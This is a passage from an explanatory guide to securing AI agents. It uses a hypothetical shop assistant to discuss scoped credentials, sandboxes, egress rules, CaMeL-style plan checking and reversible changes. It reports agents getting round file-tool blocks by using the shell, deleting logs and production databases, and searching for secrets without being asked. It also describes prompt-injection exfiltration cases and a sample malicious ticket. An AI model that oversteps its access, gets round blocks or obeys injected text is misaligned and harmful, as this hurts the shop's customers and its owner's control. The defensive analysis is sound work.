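A restriction on the account would apply to both routes. Atlassian notes that programs connecting through MCP act with the user's existing permissions. A separate Confluence account that can read only the necessary pages would therefore limit the agent better than a ban on one connection. The agent must also be unable to reach the employee's own token.

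NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited access may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain further access. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies advised organisations that train or test agents to expect the agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

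GitGuardian tested how well an agent finds credentials without a secret scanner. It gave a version of ARTEX, the attack framework from the Microsoft case, a simulated repository containing nine credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight, including a key that the next commit had deleted. It started searching for secrets within 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. The model refused to use the credentials it found. Because ARTEX is built for attacks, an ordinary coding agent may be less likely to search for credentials.

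The shop's developer can do a similar search before giving the assistant a new login. Kenney and colleagues recommend an inventory that lists each connector's owner, environment, permissions and expiry date. The developer should then give the maintenance script its own role and rotate the administrator's password and any cloud keys the shell can access.

### Official guidance on agents' credentials

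Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give broadly the same advice. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

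In one of its examples, an agent's permissions are too broad, but no credential is stolen. A company gives the agent write access to files across its computers so that it can install updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Storing credentials in a vault would not prevent this, but allowing the agent to change only the software being updated would.

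The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. If the shop's owner withdraws the assistant's access to tickets at noon, a harness that checked only that morning might keep using that access for the rest of the day. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, the guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, replacing long-lived secrets with temporary ones, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed.

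If an assistant has its own database login, the log shows which commands it ran and which the developer ran. The developer can also revoke the assistant's access without disrupting the website. A separate login doesn't reduce what the assistant can do.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) gives NIST's more recent list of ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every principle.

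OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks identity and privilege abuse third on its 2026 list for agents, according to Auth0. This category includes agents that borrow too many permissions or use old credentials for actions they shouldn't be able to take.

The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. By that standard, the shop probably shouldn't connect its assistant to customers' tickets at all. Many businesses already use agents for more important work, and the advice on narrow, temporary credentials is more practical for them.

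### The cost of narrower access

Narrow access takes more work to set up. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, points out that broad access is faster to configure and that nobody revisits it once the agent is working. He works for a security vendor, but the debugging team's decision to turn off approvals fits his account. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* likewise lists more complicated credentials as the tradeoff for finer control and clearer logs.

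Setting up the shop's three database roles would probably take an afternoon. After that, the assistant would sometimes fail at reasonable requests. If the owner asked which customers had spent the most, the database would return a permission error because `shop_read` can't read customers' names. The developer would have to decide whether to grant access to another column or answer the question personally. Each new table would need a similar decision.

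A broker adds another program to maintain, and the FRED connector shows that one wrong setting can stop a service from working. Temporary access also causes delays if a person has to approve it, and frequent requests would again lead people to approve without reading. NIST argues that consumers will keep sharing their credentials with agents unless the secure way is the easy way, and the same probably applies to developers who are short of time.

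If the developer does only part of this work, replacing the administrator login should come first. A read-only role takes a few lines of SQL and prevents deletion through the new login, whether because of a malicious ticket or the assistant's own mistake. A vault takes longer to set up and wouldn't prevent either kind of deletion if it held the administrator's password.

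## Confining execution, checking actions outside the model and making them reversible

A read-only database role limits the assistant's queries but not its shell, which still runs under the developer's account. A sandbox is an environment where the operating system limits the files, processes and network that a program can reach. These limits apply while a command runs, so they hold even if the command does more than its text suggests.

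### What a sandbox restricts

Suppose the shop's developer wants the assistant to search the website's logs with shell commands. A sandbox could limit what those commands can reach as follows.

| Resource | Without a sandbox | With a strict sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file open to the developer's account, including cloud keys | The logs, plus one folder for temporary files |
| Processes | The website and other running programs, which may hold secrets in memory | Only programs that the command itself started |
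| Environment variables | Every value the harness received when it started | Only the values the developer lists |
| Network | Any address | No address, or a short list |

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that a command with open network access can send out any key it can read, while a command that can write anywhere can alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and then use that program's network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the agent's own settings and to the commands that git runs automatically, even inside the project folder.

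The sandbox has to cover every tool. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. In a lab test, Microsoft read a project's API key on a build server through the file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox.

Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, blocked its file tools from opening a project's .env file in 2025, so the agent read the file with a shell command, according to Willison.

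A developer can close both kinds of gap by starting the whole harness inside one boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this for unattended work, where it describes the shell-only sandbox as insufficient.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

These boundaries differ mainly in what they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices.

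| Boundary | What the agent gets | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A restricted view of the existing machine | The kernel, the installed programs and any files the rules leave readable |
| Container | Its own files and programs | The kernel and any folders the developer connects |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware, the software that divides it up, and any folders the developer connects |

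An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared kernel may be able to escape from a process sandbox or a container. Escaping from a virtual machine usually takes a flaw in the software that runs it, so a virtual machine is the strongest of the three boundaries, though it also takes the most work to set up.

For a small shop, the connections the developer adds are probably a bigger risk than kernel flaws. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed program with access to Docker's control socket, the channel for managing containers, effectively has access to the host. Credentials inside the sandbox are also a risk. If the shop's assistant ran in a virtual machine that held the administrator's connection string, it could still delete every order. The PocketOS agent could also have sent its deletion request from a virtual machine if the token had been stored there.

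### What two coding agents do by default

Claude Code and Codex have similar sandboxes but different defaults. The Codex column comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
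| Can they use the network? | The user or a classifier decides on each new host | No, unless the user allows it |
| Does it work directly on Windows? | No | Yes, with a separate Windows version |

Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code's commands can read most files on the computer, including credential files that the user hasn't listed as forbidden. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, which normally needs approval unless a saved rule already allows the command. Li found a similar link between allow rules and the sandbox in Codex.

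Users can turn off the retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. A developer who relies on the sandbox for security needs both settings, which take a minute to change.

OpenAI's hosted version of Codex runs in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured, for example to download private code. The service removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

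### Egress control and its limits

Egress control is a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits which network destinations a program may contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested host against a list.

Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. This would help the shop, because a sandboxed command couldn't log in to the database even if it found the administrator's password. But it can also block a developer's scripts that need a database. Anthropic's documented workaround is to run such a script outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. If the script is in the project folder, the agent can edit it before it runs.

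OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that its own policy is to allow the destinations it expects Codex to need, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

But an allowed destination can still carry stolen data. Willison has collected several demonstrations of this.

| Product | What the rules allowed | How the data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (January 2026) | Anthropic's own service | Hidden instructions supplied the attacker's Anthropic key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account |
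| Antigravity (November 2025) | webhook.site, a service that records incoming requests | The agent put cloud keys in a web address there |
| Salesforce's Agentforce (September 2025) | A Salesforce image domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered the domain and received customers' details in requests for an image |
| Claude's web-fetching tool (July 2026) | Links on pages that the tool had already fetched | A site offered one link per letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them |

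In the Cowork case the host was trustworthy but the account belonged to the attacker, and a rule based on host names can't block one account while allowing others on the same host. Guan's attack on Copilot used GitHub in the same way. A further weakness of Claude Code's proxy is that, by default, it relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so the program may be able to disguise its real destination.

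More detailed rules can distinguish between operations on the same site, such as reading a page and posting a comment, whereas a host rule has to allow both or neither. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which does this by checking individual requests against an approved map of the site's operations. The researchers leave open how to check the meaning of free text inside a permitted request.

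Removing network access altogether is simpler for jobs that don't need it, such as searching the shop's logs. Even then, the model's provider receives whatever the model reads.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent theft by prompt injection is to break up the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He thinks the last is generally the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing requests. OpenAI says injected text can still make the answers wrong.

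Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for build servers, covers more attacks than the trifecta because its third capability includes changing things as well as sending data out. If text in a ticket leads the shop's assistant to delete every order, the Rule of Two covers the attack but the trifecta doesn't, because no data leaves the shop.

The shop's assistant has all three capabilities that the rule prohibits combining. The developer can divide its work into separate sessions so that no session has all three.

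| Session | Reads untrusted text | Reaches sensitive systems | Changes or sends things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a ticket | Yes | No, only that customer's own details | Yes, it saves a draft reply |
| Searching the website's logs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answering the owner's questions about orders | No | Yes | No |
| Maintaining the server | No | Yes | Yes |

The logs are untrusted because they record text that visitors choose, such as the page addresses they request. The sessions also can't share a memory. If the log session saved a note and the maintenance session read it, a visitor's text could reach the session that makes changes.

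The maintenance session follows the Rule of Two but could still delete the production database by mistake, even without an attacker, because it has sensitive access and the power to make changes. The PocketOS agent apparently had the same two capabilities and read no text from outsiders. Reducing this risk requires limits on the changes themselves.

### Checking actions with ordinary code

Ordinary code can check a proposed action against facts the model can't alter. For example, the shop's clean-up tool could look up each order's expiry date and refuse to remove orders that haven't expired. The result wouldn't depend on how confident the model was, or on whether the mistake came from the model or from a ticket. ShellPlan applies the same idea to shell commands.

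Such checks are easy to write for one operation but harder when untrusted text passes through several tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks that text through a whole task. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use separate models for planning and reading.

Suppose the shop's owner asks an assistant to read ticket 812 and email its author the delivery date of the order it mentions.

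1. The planning model receives the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts an order number, looks up the date and emails it to the author's registered address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the order number. An instruction in the ticket can make it return a wrong number but can't add a step to the program.
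4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Values that it calculates from other values inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels.

If the ticket's author gave somebody else's order number, the plan would still run as written, so fixing the plan in advance isn't enough to protect the other customer's delivery date. But a policy could require that the email's recipient be allowed to read everything in it, and the interpreter would then block the email.

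### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers first tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom helped to develop CaMeL, summarise the 2025 result in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They write that CaMeL gave much better security than limiting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

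They then tested it with newer models in a version of AgentDojo where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents. They set no policies, so the results reflect only the fixed plans. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed, and its last column shows how often attacks succeeded without CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL is their extension for groups of agents.

| Model | Tasks without CaMeL | Tasks with CaMeL | Tasks with multi-CaMeL | Attacks without CaMeL |
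|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

The task figures for Fable 5 exclude 52 tasks that the model refused even without an attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. Ordinary CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% or less for every model, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero.

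Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after seeing a result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches it planned. Stronger models anticipate more of the branches they will need, though not reliably. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 67.0% with ordinary CaMeL.

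Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 20 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model might still be vulnerable to stronger attacks than those in the benchmark. CaMeL's advantage is that its limits don't depend on how persuasive an attack is. It makes most sense for work with predictable steps and serious consequences, such as payments.

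The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinator passed a summary of database records to an agent that sends messages. The summary contained an attacker's instruction. The second agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it emailed the records to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the second agent's planning model never receives the summary.

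Policies can block legitimate work too. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026, *CaMeLoT*) ran CaMeL with policies on AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Without any attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks, and the policies blocked at least 17 of the other 48. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so the total effect on task completion isn't clear.

### Rules about the order of actions

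CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, which makes it awkward to require one action before another. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of every possible path and tests rules on each. In the shop, such a rule could be:

**AG**(delete_orders ⇒ backup_called)

**AG** means "at every step of every path", so the rule rejects any plan that could delete orders without first calling the backup tool. The checker returns a path that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the plan.

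The researchers tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds to CaMeL, not how often the addition would matter. Unlike CaMeL's main protections, such rules also work against an agent's own mistakes. But the check happens before the plan runs, so it can't verify that a planned backup will succeed.

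### What a fixed plan leaves open

An attacker may still be able to choose which branch of a plan the agent follows. If the shop's plan issued a refund for a lost parcel and otherwise drafted a reply, a customer could get a refund just by claiming the parcel was lost. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and they used fake buttons to lead an agent down a dangerous path already in its plan.

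The labels can also be wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases where CaMeL's interpreter still treats a value as trusted after an untrusted condition has influenced it. They also showed that repeated attempts can leak information, because whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret.

### Making changes reversible

A check can approve the wrong action, so it helps if the owner can undo the action. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, describes two kinds of protection that the shop could copy.

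Staged changes wait in a list until somebody applies them. On Railway, a user can first review the differences and discard individual changes. Reviewing changes together is better than approving each command because the user sees the combined result.

Delayed deletion, like Railway's 48-hour window, gives people time to notice a mistake. The shop could add a column to its orders table for the time when somebody removed an order, and have the website hide any order with an entry there. The clean-up service would then use this database role:

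```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_clean LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, expires_on), UPDATE (removed_at)
  ON orders TO shop_clean;
```

This role can hide an order but can't delete it. Clearing the entry brings the order back. A scheduled job with a different login would permanently delete hidden orders after seven days, and the assistant couldn't start that job.

Changes to the database's structure are harder to undo, so the agent should try them on a copy first. In the Prisma case, the agent gave the tool the address of the production database when the tool needed a disposable one. If the agent's environment has a login only for the copy, the same mistake produces a connection error. The developer should also replace customers' names and addresses in the copy with invented ones, or a leak from the copy would be as bad as one from production.

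Backups protect against mistakes that nobody notices in time, as long as the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's backups disappeared from its dashboard along with the database. The shop could avoid this by having a separate account collect a copy every night and keeping that account's login off the shop's server. The developer should practise restoring a copy, since a broken backup may go unnoticed until the shop needs it.

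With nightly backups, the shop can still lose up to a day's orders. Backups also can't undo the theft of a customer list, so reversibility helps much more with destroyed data than with leaked data.

### When human approval helps

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people pay more attention to rare requests that describe a whole piece of work. A good sandbox can remove the need to ask about routine commands, so that users can focus on such requests.

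The approval request also needs to describe the action's effect. A shop owner can't tell much from "Run the maintenance script?" but would see an obvious reason to refuse "Remove 4,812 orders from the live shop, including 37 that haven't shipped?" Ordinary code should calculate those numbers, because a model that has misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

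Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but doubts that it can stop every attack. He gives the example of a package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download is malicious but looks like ordinary setup. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

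### The shop assistant, rewired

The developer could combine these measures as follows.

| Part | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | The assistant reads them with all its other powers available | Each ticket gets its own session, which can read that ticket, look up a delivery date and save a plain-text draft |
| Questions about orders | The administrator's connection string is in the prompt | A separate service holds the read-only login and runs the queries |
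| Shell | It can reach everything open to the developer's account | It runs in a container with a read-only copy of the logs, no credentials and no network |
| Maintenance | A script deletes orders from whichever database its settings name | Fixed tools restart the website, delete old log files and hide expired orders |
| Backups | The design doesn't mention any | A separate account collects a copy every night |

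The harness runs outside the shell's container, under an account with no access to the database passwords. A broker adds the key for the model's provider.

In a malicious ticket, a customer complains about a late parcel and also instructs any AI assistant to run a command, look up a stranger's order and add every customer's address to the reply.

1. The harness opens a new session for the ticket. In the worst case, the model obeys everything it reads.
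2. The model can't run the command because this session has no shell. It also has no tool that returns addresses.
3. The model asks for the delivery date of the stranger's order. The service compares that order's owner with the customer number from the website's login system, and refuses.
4. The model saves a draft with whatever the attacker wants it to say.
5. The owner reads the draft and decides whether to send it.

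The attacker can still show the owner a false draft. The draft might promise a refund, and an owner who checks dozens of drafts a day may send it without reading closely. It might also target the owner, for example with a link to a fake login page. Plain text at least prevents the draft from loading an outside image. A message from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data that way when the user opened it.

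**A mistaken clean-up.** The owner asks for more disk space, and the assistant wrongly decides to remove every completed order.

1. The assistant sends the clean-up service a list of 4,812 orders.
2. The service checks the expiry dates and rejects all but 112.
3. That is still above the service's limit of 100 orders without approval, so it asks the owner. The question mentions that nine of the orders have open complaints.
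4. The owner is busy and approves it. The service hides the 112 orders.
5. Two days later, one of the nine customers writes again. The owner notices that the order is missing and restores all nine.

If nobody had noticed within a week, the scheduled job would have deleted the orders, and the owner would have needed a backup from before then. The maintenance tools would also have let the assistant delete an old log file that the owner needed to investigate a fraud. The nightly copy could not have restored that file because it covers only the database.

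The new design also protects the shop from only this assistant. If the developer keeps the administrator's password on a laptop and opens the project there in a coding agent, that agent may be able to do everything the original assistant could.
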